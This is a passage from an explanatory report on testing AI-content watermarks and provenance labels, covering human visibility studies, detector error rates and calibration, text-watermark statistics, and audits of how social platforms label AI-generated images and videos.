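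When trained raters instead compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, every watermark except SynthID did poorly, including those that had come close behind it in the other study. SynthID had an advantage because its developers had been using this kind of test to choose between versions. Still, the same watermark can pass one reasonable test of invisibility and fail another.

An average over many images can also hide a problem that affects only a few of them. Gowal and colleagues found it important to track what they call corner cases, such as black-and-white photographs, logos with a few uniform colours, slow gradients, pixel art and sparse drawings. These are rare in standard test collections but common enough among the billions of images that people generate. Suppose a watermark were visible in half of the images in one of the 25 categories and in none of the others. The overall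 rate of reported flaws would rise by at most two percentage points, but people who mainly generated images in that category would often see the watermark.

### Why quality scores can't replace viewers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so developers also use automatic scores. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the average squared difference between the pixels of two images. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. Two watermarks can have the same PSNR even if one is much easier to see. For example, in an image of 1536 by 1536 pixels, a watermark that changes every pixel by 1.6 brightness levels out of 255 has a PSNR of about 44 decibels, and few people would notice it. A watermark that changes a single square of 49 by 49 pixels by 50 levels has about the same PSNR but leaves an obvious blotch.

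In the comparison of the eight watermarks, VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q, a watermark from Adobe, similarly got strong automatic scores but did badly with human raters. Gowal and colleagues write in one place that automatic scores "tend to correlate" with human judgement, but in another that they see little correlation. They used the scores mainly to compare versions during development, and relied on people to decide whether a watermark was invisible.

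Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own earlier watermark, VideoSeal-0.0. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older watermark has small but very visible flaws that distort its score. Squared error treats smooth and textured areas alike, although people notice flaws more readily in smooth ones, where older watermarks often show up as waves or blobs. The researchers stopped training on such scores and instead trained the watermark against a second network that tries to tell marked images from originals. They also weakened the pattern wherever a formula predicted that people would see it. These methods approximate a human viewer better, but someone still has to test them with real people.

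Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, point out that viewers can notice a watermark by switching back and forth between the marked image and the original. So they added scores that model this switching and the properties of the display.

A difference that is invisible in a still picture can become visible when it changes over time. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) tested a watermark made of slight variations in a scene's lighting. For comparison, the researchers made a white light alternate slowly between two levels, one 3% dimmer than the other. People usually can't notice a colour difference that small in a still image, but fifteen participants, doing five trials each, saw the flicker 98.67% of the time. A video watermark that varies from frame to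 frame could have the same problem, so testing it on still frames isn't enough.

### What "no significant difference" proves

In the outside study, Gowal and colleagues treated a watermark as invisible if the rates of reported flaws in marked and unmarked images did not differ significantly. This rule is risky because a study that is too small can miss a real difference.

Take again a watermark with a d′ of 0.2, whose expected score in a two-way forced choice is about 56% (more exactly, 55.6%). Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of telling that score from 50%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of trials needed is:

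n = [1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.556 × 0.444)]² / (0.556 − 0.5)² ≈ 490

With 50 trials, the test would detect the watermark less than one time in five, so a researcher who took a non-significant result as proof would usually conclude that the watermark was invisible.

The study with outside raters was much larger, but it could still miss a small effect. If raters reported flaws in 20% of the unmarked images and all the ratings were independent, a watermark that raised the rate by one percentage point would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Across ten billion images, an increase of that size would mean 100 million more images with reported flaws.

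Psychologists have long disputed the same inference in research on unconscious perception and learning. In one common experiment, people search for a letter T among several Ls. They get faster at layouts that appear repeatedly, and the researchers then test whether they can recognise those layouts. When the score is not significantly above chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies with 181 such analyses. Of these, 78.5% found no significant recognition. The other 21.5% did, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if nobody ever recognised anything.

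The typical sample was 16 people, which gave a test only about a 21% chance of detecting an average-sized effect. When Vadillo and colleagues pooled only the non-significant results, which had been reported as showing no awareness, they still found that people recognised some of the layouts.

A null result can still be right. Vadillo and colleagues also calculated whether each result better fitted awareness or no awareness, and most favoured no awareness, though never strongly. Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, re-examined 26 null results from eight studies of whether stimuli that people don't consciously see affect their behaviour. They used tests that could detect an effect even if it ran in opposite directions in different people, and found none. Their conclusion is more convincing than the original null results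 because they tested a specific way those results could have been wrong.

*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) describes a study in which ten people each saw 200 AI-generated images, half of them watermarked, and said whether each one had a watermark. They were right 49.83% of the time, which the paper presents as proof that the watermark is "visually imperceptible". With 2,000 answers, the average is fairly precise. If the answers are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 47.6% to 52%. The result is much less informative about individuals. If one of the ten could score 60% while the others guessed, the expected average would be 51%, well within that range. If only a minority of people can notice the watermark, a group of ten may also include none of them.

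Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, simulated a similar problem. In one of their scenarios, a quarter of the participants can perceive the stimulus and average 56.4% correct, but the whole group averages only 51.6%. The researchers propose a test that also examines how much individual scores vary. If everyone is guessing, chance produces a known amount of variation, so a larger amount suggests that some participants are not guessing.

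Their test also detects people who score well below 50% because they perceive a difference but consistently give the wrong answer, for instance by mixing up the buttons. With watermarks, a viewer might mistake the marked image for the original. This is plausible because the ten people in the 2026 study rated the marked images slightly higher for quality than the unmarked ones, at 3.33 out of 5 compared with 3.15. When Lublinsky and colleagues simulated a group whose scores spread widely on both sides of 50%, their test almost always detected that some people could perceive the stimulus, while conventional tests almost never did.

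An equivalence test would address the designer's question more directly. The researcher decides in advance what score would be too high, say 55%, and then tests whether the data rule it out. If viewers are guessing, about 610 trials give an 80% chance of ruling out 55%. Ruling out scores below 45% as well takes about 850 trials. A study with too few trials would fail to show that the watermark is unnoticeable, because it couldn't rule out the unacceptable score. The study of ten people would pass such a test for its average score, so its data support a more modest claim than the paper's.

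Researchers could feasibly run a similar test on each person. Ruling out a score of 60% for one person takes about 150 trials. Testing 60 people, with repeat rounds for those who are guessing but fail through bad luck, would take about 11,000 answers, close to the 10,000 ratings that Gowal and colleagues collected for each watermark.

The developers' best defence is that their test conditions were stricter than ordinary viewing, which is why Gowal and colleagues call their internal studies "extremely conservative". Stricter conditions also reduce the number of trials needed to show that people notice the watermark. If seeing both copies doubled d′ from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected score would rise to 61%, and about 120 trials would be enough.

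This defence is persuasive for a casual user looking at a single picture, but weaker for someone who sees thousands of pictures from the same generator and may learn to spot the mark, as the developers did.

### Listening tests

Audio researchers often ask listeners to rate sound quality rather than to say whether they can hear the watermark. *XAttnMark* (2025) used MUSHRA, a test in which listeners score recordings from 0 to 100 with the original available for reference. Some of the recordings are hidden copies of the original. Of the 16 participants, the researchers kept the scores of the 12 who identified the hidden copies reliably enough. These copies scored about 95. Of the five watermarks, AudiowMark scored about 94, XAttnMark 91, WavMark 88, and TimbreWM, the lowest, around 80. A score of 91 suggests good sound quality, but a listener could hear a faint change every time and still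 give that score.

Tests from 2026 have similar weaknesses. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) recruited listeners online and found its watermarked speech comparable in quality to natural recordings. The test included attention checks, and the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness so that listeners couldn't detect the watermark by volume. But each person rated only five utterances, far too few to identify a listener with unusually good hearing.

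*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested a watermark in conditions closer to real use. Its eight participants listened through one smartphone to speech from another, as in a phone call, and reported few noticeable flaws. Such a small sample is a serious weakness when testing a watermark that relies on high frequencies, because people's ability to hear them varies so much.

*Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) used an ABX test, in which a listener hears two different recordings and decides which one a third recording matches. This measures whether people can hear a difference. The paper reports a score comparable to those of WavMark and another established watermark, AudioSeal, and calls the difference "close to imperceptible". However, a comparable score doesn't show that people can't hear this watermark, because they may be able to hear the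 other two as well. To show that, the score should be compared with what listeners would get by guessing.

### Text and the Gemini experiment

The idea of a sensory threshold doesn't apply to text, since a reader can see every word. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, which the reader can't see. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's SynthID-Text creates this pattern. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. SynthID-Text draws several candidates from that list and puts them through a knockout tournament. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine each candidate's scores, and the candidate with the higher score wins each match. Over a long passage, the winning tokens score higher than chance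 would predict, and software with the key can detect this.

The watermark chooses only among tokens that the model could have picked anyway. In the version Google uses, each response has the same average probability across all possible keys as it would without the watermark. The researchers therefore asked whether the watermark made responses worse, not whether people could detect it.

One experiment tested a watermark on users of Google's Gemini chatbot. The system sent a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to a model without it. Users could give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up feedback differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down feedback by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermark, but neither was statistically significant.

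This is strong evidence that the watermark did not noticeably reduce the overall usefulness of Gemini's answers. The users were asking their own questions, and random assignment makes other explanations for a difference unlikely. But the precision depends on the number of ratings, which may be far below the number of responses. If users had rated one response in a hundred, and 70% of the ratings were positive, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. If 1% of those ratings were for poems, and the watermark cut approval of poems by 20 points, the overall share of positive ratings would fall by 0.2 points, which the experiment would probably miss.

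The experiment can't show whether anyone noticed the watermark. A user who sensed something odd about the wording might still give a useful answer a thumbs-up, and a thumbs-down could mean the facts were wrong. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reported that users' satisfaction "didn't change" with the watermark. This fairly summarizes the average but leaves out the margin of error and possible effects on particular kinds of text.

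Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions. The raters showed no significant preference for either on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This comparison is less sensitive than a side-by-side test of images that are identical except for the watermark, because the two answers are separate texts that can differ in many other ways.

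The watermark makes different responses more alike, a side effect that the researchers acknowledge but neither study could detect. Because the scores depend on the key and the previous four tokens, the same short phrase makes the same next words more likely each time it appears in a new response. A person who rates one answer cannot see this, but a teacher who reads 30 essays that students generated from the same assignment might. Testing for it would require showing people whole sets of responses.

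## Laboratory tests of the software that reads watermarks

In a laboratory test of a watermark reader, researchers know which items carry a mark, so they can count the reader's errors. The results depend heavily on where they set the cutoff and what content they test.

### Turning a score into a verdict

After training SynthID's reader, Gowal and colleagues decided what false positive rate they would accept and set the cutoff, the score above which the reader reports a watermark, to produce that rate. They could then measure the true positive rate, which is the share of marked images that the reader reports. Neither rate means much alone, since a reader that reported a watermark in every image would have a true positive rate of 100%.

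The false positive rate must be very low because large platforms handle so many images. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion unmarked images would produce a million false positives. If the platform also received a million marked images and the software detected nearly all of them, about half of its detections would be wrong.

A very low false-positive rate requires a stricter cutoff, which can miss many marks. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked images follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages five standard deviations apart. A cutoff that allows one false positive in a thousand catches 97% of the marks, but one that allows one in a million catches only 60%. Some researchers instead report AUROC, the chance that a random marked item scores higher than a random unmarked one. In this example, AUROC is 99.98% regardless of the cutoff. Gowal and colleagues found AUROC too insensitive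 because it mostly reflects cutoffs with far too many false positives.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million unmarked images without a single false positive. Some developers instead assume that the bits a reader extracts from an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips, and calculate how often enough of them would match a real message by chance. Google DeepMind's researchers rejected this approach because real bits usually don't behave that way, so the calculated rate can be misleading.

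### Calibration and the answer "uncertain"

Gowal and colleagues recommend calibrating the reader on held-out examples, meaning images that played no part in its training. The developer collects n unmarked images and compares each new image with them:

p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 9,999 examples, four of which score as high as the new image, p₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the developer's limit is 0.1%, the reader reports a watermark. This procedure keeps the false positive rate within the limit without any assumption about the shape of the score curves. But with n examples, p₀ cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples.

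The guarantee holds only if the calibration examples resemble the unmarked images that the reader will process. A reader calibrated on photographs might produce too many false positives on logos or pixel art. The developer can fix this by changing the examples, without retraining the reader.

A second set of examples, all marked, gives a corresponding number, p₁, which is low when the new image scores below almost all of them. The reader can answer "watermark" when only p₀ is low, "no watermark" when only p₁ is low, and "uncertain" otherwise. The developer can then limit both kinds of error at once, but some images get no definite answer.

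Error rates that leave out uncertain cases can make a watermark reader seem more accurate than it is. Dathathri and colleagues describe a reader for text watermarks that abstains as often as necessary to reach a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on the remaining texts. If such a reader abstained on 40% of marked texts, it would find only 57% of all the marks. If a platform showed no label for either "uncertain" or "no watermark" results, its users also couldn't tell the two apart.

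### The SynthID-O benchmark

Gowal and colleagues tested how well SynthID-O and the seven other watermarks from their rater study survive editing. They marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 everyday transformations, such as rotation, compression, filters and added text. They ran the test once with the strength of each transformation chosen at random within a range, and once at the harshest setting. Each watermark had a single detection cutoff for all 30 transformations, which gave an average false positive rate of 0.1% at the harshest settings.

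The table shows the share of marked images that each reader detected. Where tied scores left a range of possible values, it gives the midpoint.

| Watermark | Random strength | Harshest settings | Harshest combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| VideoSeal-1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| VideoSeal-0.0 | 78.6% | 61.6% | 28.4% |
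| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 27.5% |
| InvisMark | 70.2% | 60.3% | 7.4% |
| TrustMark-P | 66.5% | 54.4% | 4.5% |

Every reader found at least 99.9% of the marks in unaltered images, so a test on those alone would have shown almost no difference between them. StegaStamp survived added noise perfectly but was detectable in only about a quarter of images after spatial changes. SynthID-O missed about 0.02% of images when the changes were applied at random strengths, and about 2% after the harshest combinations of changes.

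SynthID-O's lead is large, but Google DeepMind ran the benchmark itself and chose the 30 transformations. It had also trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of changes. Gowal and colleagues argue that other developers overlooked common changes such as small rotations and flips. If so, part of the gap may reflect which changes each developer prepared for, and the ranking could differ for changes missing from Google DeepMind's list. Tests by an independent laboratory with its own list would provide stronger evidence.

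The false positive rate is an average too. If one of the 30 transformations caused all the false positives, its rate could be as high as 3% while the average stayed at 0.1%. A platform that applied that transformation to every upload would get 30 times as many false positives as it expected.

The researchers tested visibility and robustness on different images. The outside raters judged visibility on generated pictures of 1536 by 1536 pixels, including logos and pixel art. The robustness test used photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, because the researchers considered photorealistic content the most likely source of misinformation. Gowal and colleagues say that a watermark can be more fragile in unusual images, so the results on photographs don't establish how well the mark survives in a flat-coloured logo. When the researchers kept the photographs at their original sizes, which were mostly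 smaller, detection at the harshest settings was somewhat lower but still above 97%.

Finding a watermark is easier than recovering the message inside it. At random strengths, SynthID-O's reader recovered 99.59% of individual bits. If errors were independent, it would recover the whole 136-bit message only about 57% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged images, and developers can add redundancy that the benchmark left out. Still, a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that a reader can identify which company's system made an image.

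A deployed reader may also be weaker than the one in the benchmark. Gowal and colleagues expect readers to run far more often than the software that adds marks, and mention the option of starting with a faster, less robust reader to save computing power.

### A text watermark, worked through

Text watermarks are harder to read because the amount of evidence depends on what the model is writing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that makes that amount easy to calculate. Before the model picks each token, the system uses the previous token to determine a random split of the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, then makes the favoured tokens more likely. A reader with the rule can rebuild the lists without running the model and count the favoured tokens in the text.

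If G is that count, T the length of the text and γ the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list, the reader's score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If each word is one token and half the vocabulary is on the favoured list, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain an average of 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If a marked text contains 130, its z-score is (130 − 100)/7.07 = 4.24. This exceeds a cutoff of 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

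If the model has no choice about half of the words, because they belong to a name, a quotation or a fixed phrase, the watermark can influence only the other 100. About 65 of those will be on the favoured list, along with about 50 of the fixed words by chance, for a total of 115. That gives a z of 2.12, which is too low for the software to detect the watermark.

A longer text can make up for this, because z grows with the square root of the length when the share of favoured words stays the same. Text with no fixed words reaches a z of 4 at about 180 words, while text with half its words fixed needs about 710. These are averages, so an individual text can fall on either side of the cutoff. Among 200-word texts that average 130 favoured words, the software would find the mark in only about 59%.

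Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stronger mark. Their roughly 500 texts of 200 tokens each averaged 159.5 favoured tokens, and the reader detected 98.4% of the texts at a cutoff of 4. A calculation from the average alone would predict only about one miss in two million, because it leaves out the differences between texts. Most of the missed texts gave the model little choice of words, typically where it was reproducing a passage it had memorised.

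*TextSeal* (2026) derives a similar result for a different text watermark. Unmarked texts have an average score of T, while marked texts average at least T + 0.645H, where H measures how much choice the model had across the text. When the model has no choice, H is zero and marked texts are no longer guaranteed a higher average score.

Developers of deployed systems acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that detection works poorly on short samples, and that factual passages and code carry less of the mark. When Claude only proofreads a person's writing, it may make too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce the variety of their answers. A watermark that works well on one model may therefore work less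 well on its successor, even if the watermark and the software that reads it stay the same.

Text watermarks have one advantage over image watermarks. Because the developer controls the random lists, the developer can calculate the false positive rate instead of measuring it on a huge set of examples. The calculation can still fail on repetitive text. If the favoured list after "Barack" includes "Obama", a human-written article that repeats the name 50 times will contain 50 favoured words because of a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

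### The July 2026 forensic study

Tamim and Khan (2026) reported much worse results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. They asked whether watermark evidence would meet the standards of US federal courts, and tested three methods with the open-source toolkit described in *MarkLLM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The methods were Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method; Unigram, which uses the same favoured list for every word; and the toolkit's own implementation of SynthID-Text.

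Tamim and Khan generated 30 watermarked texts with each method and ran the readers on the unaltered texts. The first method's reader missed the watermark in 21 of the 30 texts (70%), Unigram's in 25 (83%) and SynthID-Text's in 24 (80%). These figures are imprecise because the samples are small (the 95% confidence interval for the first method is 52% to 83%), but the lower ends of all three intervals are far above the 1.6% miss rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported. Tamim and Khan themselves cite an earlier evaluation in which a reader detected 99.8% of unaltered SynthID texts.

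The most important difference is probably length. Each text in the study was 50 tokens, or two to three sentences, and the EU code exempts text this short. If half the vocabulary was on the favoured list, a 50-token text needed at least 40 favoured tokens to pass the study's cutoff of 4. A watermark that makes the model choose favoured tokens 76% of the time would reach 40 in about 31% of texts, close to the 30% the study found for the first method. With 200 tokens, the same watermark would pass almost every time, provided the model had a similar amount of choice between tokens.

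The cutoff matters nearly as much. Dathathri and colleagues report detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, while a cutoff of 4 allows only about 0.003%. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the imaginary 50-token text would need only 34 favoured tokens to be flagged, and the software would find about 93% of the marks. The looser cutoff could suit a teacher who wants a reason to look more closely at an essay, but a court would have good reason to insist on the stricter one.

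SynthID-Text's result has another cause. Its reader averages many scores of 0 or 1, one for each layer of the tournament that selects each token. In unmarked text, the average is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4mn)) for m layers and n tokens, as Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains. With 30 layers, the standard deviation is about 0.013 for 50 tokens and 0.006 for 200.

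Tamim and Khan used a weighted version of this average and a fixed band, counting any score within 0.03 of 0.5 as "uncertain". Suppose a marked text averages 0.52. At 200 tokens, that is about three standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, which would score that high only about once in a thousand times. A cutoff adjusted for length could therefore detect the mark, but the fixed band would give "uncertain" however long the text was. All 24 of the study's SynthID misses were "uncertain" results rather than reports of no watermark.

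Google DeepMind's open-source code also includes a more advanced reader, which developers must train separately for each secret key on text that resembles their system's output. The fixed band in the study involved no such training. Tamim and Khan write that they did not test Google's production system and can't say how it would perform.

The study also found false positives. The SynthID reader flagged 10 of 184 reworded human texts (5.4%) as watermarked, including a standard sentence from a typing test. The other two readers flagged none of 237. Tamim and Khan also found that moving the SynthID cutoff by 10% would change 93.6% of its verdicts. The share is so high because 10% of the 0.5 cutoff is 0.05, which is most of the reader's usable range of about 0.07. The main experiment tested deliberate removal. After software reworded the texts, the readers missed almost all of the marks they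 had initially found.

Tamim and Khan also scored each method out of 60 on criteria such as documentation, peer review and error rates. Unigram missed the most watermarks but scored highest, with exactly the 40 points needed to count as "conditionally forensic ready". A buyer or regulator using a similar checklist could approve software that misses most watermarks.

The study therefore gives good evidence that some available configurations fail on very short texts, but it doesn't establish an error rate for any deployed product. Anthropic says that Claude uses "a version of" SynthID-Text, but its explanation of the watermark gives no error rates, so users can't tell from it how well the software that reads the watermark would perform on a 50-token message or a 500-token essay.

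### When the watermark or reader changes

Gowal and colleagues define a version of SynthID by its encoder, the software that adds the mark, because developers can replace a reader quickly but can't replace the marks in files that people have already downloaded and shared. Each new encoder puts another kind of mark into circulation, and the readers have to recognise all of them.

This becomes harder as versions accumulate. If a platform runs five readers, one for each version, and each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could be nearly 0.5%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the developer would have to hold each reader to about 0.02%, and the stricter cutoffs would miss more marks. The developer could instead train a single reader to recognise every version, but an update that improves its performance on new marks could make it worse at finding old ones. Tests on newly generated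 images wouldn't reveal the loss, and a user who uploaded a three-year-old picture would see "nothing found".

A weakness in an old encoder also lasts as long as the images it marked. The developer can train the reader to resist a new attack, but can't make the marks already in circulation more varied or harder to copy. For text, a developer who changes the secret key must train a new version of Google DeepMind's advanced reader and keep the old one to read earlier texts.

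Changing a model's settings can also make its watermark less reliable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models whose text carries a watermark, including several released before the EU duty took effect. For six of these, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses among likely words. Text that Claude generated before its model supported marking may have no watermark at all. The software that reads the watermarks is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, so most people can't yet check an old Claude text themselves.

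## Audits of marking and labelling on live platforms

An audit tests the whole marking and labelling process on a live service, including steps that laboratory tests usually leave out, such as uploading a file and displaying a label. Auditors make images or videos with an AI tool, so they know the files are AI-generated. They then post them on a social network or submit them to a company's public reader, and count how many the company recognises. They don't need the company's permission or access to its software.

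In October 2025, Indicator published the results of a three-week audit of Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the audit's 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share of AI images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The newest audit, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026), used more generators but far fewer files. On 21 September, the researchers asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The researchers posted them from an empty account and checked for labels 24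 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 95% confidence interval for September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 59% to 94% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested | |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested | |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 36% to 78% |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | 22% to 64% |
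| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) | 31% to 86% |

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's 2025 findings and said, without going on the record, that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not answer Indicator's requests for comment.

### Where the signal was lost

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked each of the 17 files before uploading it and found a machine-readable mark in 15. The exceptions were an image and a video from the generator Luma, both of which had only a visible watermark. Instagram still labelled the image, and YouTube labelled the video. The platforms may have recognised the visible watermark, or YouTube may have used an internal detection system that it introduced in May 2026 without explaining how it works. A label is therefore weak evidence that the platform read the hidden signal. YouTube also failed to label three videos that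 did carry machine-readable signals.

Platforms often strip the mark when content is uploaded. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. None of them kept the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic. Google told the newspaper that Content Credentials were one part of its approach and that adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and the other companies did not respond. Meta and Pinterest had promised to use Content Credentials to label images, but not videos.

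A platform can read a record before deleting it, so it can still label the post. The deletion mainly affects people who see the file after someone has downloaded it and posted it elsewhere. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone. Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still find the remaining ones, presumably the SynthID watermark. This supports the EU code's advice to use a watermark as well as metadata. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI signal into the downloaded files.

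Users can also remove a mark by accident. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped out metadata that many platforms rely on. An auditor who moves files this way would wrongly blame the platform for the loss.

In July 2026, the Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis tested Meta's public reader on 40 images from Meta's Muse Image generator (*Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, 2026). The reader recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after the journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Because both tests used the same images, cropping clearly caused the failures.

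Meta said on its website that the reader could identify cropped images, but told Reuters that heavy cropping might remove the signal. Crops that heavy aren't unusual. Trimming a widescreen picture (16:9) to fill an upright phone screen (9:16) keeps only 32% of its area.

At other times the mark survives but the platform's software doesn't read it, as happened on LinkedIn with the plain IPTC field in Meta AI's images. According to IPTC, TikTok and YouTube also ignored the field in March, while Instagram recognised some of the images. Google's and OpenAI's C2PA records follow different versions of the standard, so a platform may read one and miss the other, as Pinterest did. IPTC recommends that generators write both the plain field and a C2PA record, so a platform that checks only one still finds a signal.

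The September audit found similar gaps. TikTok labelled the files from Google and from X's chatbot Grok, but missed both OpenAI files and an image from the generator Runway. X labelled the files from Google, OpenAI and Runway, but missed those from Adobe and from ByteDance's video editor CapCut. All of these files had valid C2PA records when the researchers uploaded them.

A platform may read the mark but show no label, or put the label where few people look. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outside auditor can't distinguish internal use from a failure to read the data. In the Washington Post test, YouTube's notice did not mention AI and appeared in the video's description, where viewers had to click to see it.

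Hidden labels were still common in 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and found that only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest. Instagram had labelled 82% of the researchers' own uploads, but if the 60% figure also applied to those labels, someone scrolling past would have seen a label on only about half of the uploads.

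People who see no label can try a public reader, if the company offers one. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS found no dedicated reader at seven of thirteen providers. They also ran 243 tests, in which only one company's reader recognised all the images from its own generator. Indicator wrote that it had "fooled" the other readers, which suggests that it altered some of the images first.

A perfect score is hard to get. If the testers had divided their 243 tests evenly among the six readers, each would have faced about 40. A reader that recognised 98% of images would have only a 45% chance of getting all 40 right. The result shows that five of the readers can fail, but users also need to know how often each one fails.

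### How much a percentage depends on the sample

These samples are small, so the margins of error are wide. Instagram's 15 labels out of 105 are compatible with a true labelling rate of roughly 9% to 22%. The 22 misses out of 40 in the Reuters test are compatible with a miss rate of roughly 40% to 69% for similar images and crops. Even the perfect score on the uncropped originals is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%.

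These intervals treat each upload as an independent draw, but in practice the failures cluster. LinkedIn labelled all the Google and OpenAI content in the March audit and none of the Meta content, so its score of 67% mostly reflects how much of each the auditor posted. A different mix could have produced any score from zero to 100%. Posting ten times as many files in the same proportions would have narrowed the interval without making 67% a better estimate of what LinkedIn's users see.

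A breakdown by generator and platform is therefore more useful than an overall score. When software treats every file of a certain kind the same way, a few uploads are enough to expose a fault. The Washington Post tested only one video, which is not enough to estimate a labelling rate, but its finding that all eight platforms removed the record is good evidence that they were not set up to preserve it.

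Auditors have difficulty knowing which files the software treats alike. In March, the device Indicator used for uploading also affected whether a post got a label. In September, TikTok labelled Adobe's video but not its image. Instagram labelled a video from the generator HappyHorse but neither of the two files from its competitor Kling, although all three had the same kind of flag in their metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested one file for each combination, so they could not tell whether a fault affects every such file or occurs only sometimes. They also note that posting everything from one account in a short time may have affected the results.

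### Changes between audits

Instagram's labelling rate rose from 14% in March to 82% in September. The two audits used different mixes of generators, which can explain at most part of the rise. In September, Instagram labelled all four files from Google and OpenAI, whose C2PA records it had appeared to ignore in March. The most likely explanation is that Meta had extended what Instagram's software reads. TikTok also labelled a Meta AI image in September, after leaving such images unlabelled in March.

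Generators had also improved. The Washington Post found that Sora's developer version added no Content Credentials in 2025, but the Sora video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site in September 2026 had them.

YouTube did worse on OpenAI content in the second audit, missing the only OpenAI video in September after labelling all of OpenAI's content in March. The auditors may have used different OpenAI products each time, so this is only weak evidence of a new fault. If something did break, the audits show only that it happened within those six months, and users had no way to notice it in the meantime. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator in 2025 that audits need to be regular because nobody can assume that a system works just because a company has launched it.

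The September figures may already be out of date. In November, X was testing an automated way to detect and tag AI posts, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling AI-generated images and videos. Instagram's labelling requirement for creators did not cover images when Rijsbosch and colleagues checked it in August. Facebook is also changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026).

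### Posts that the auditors did not make

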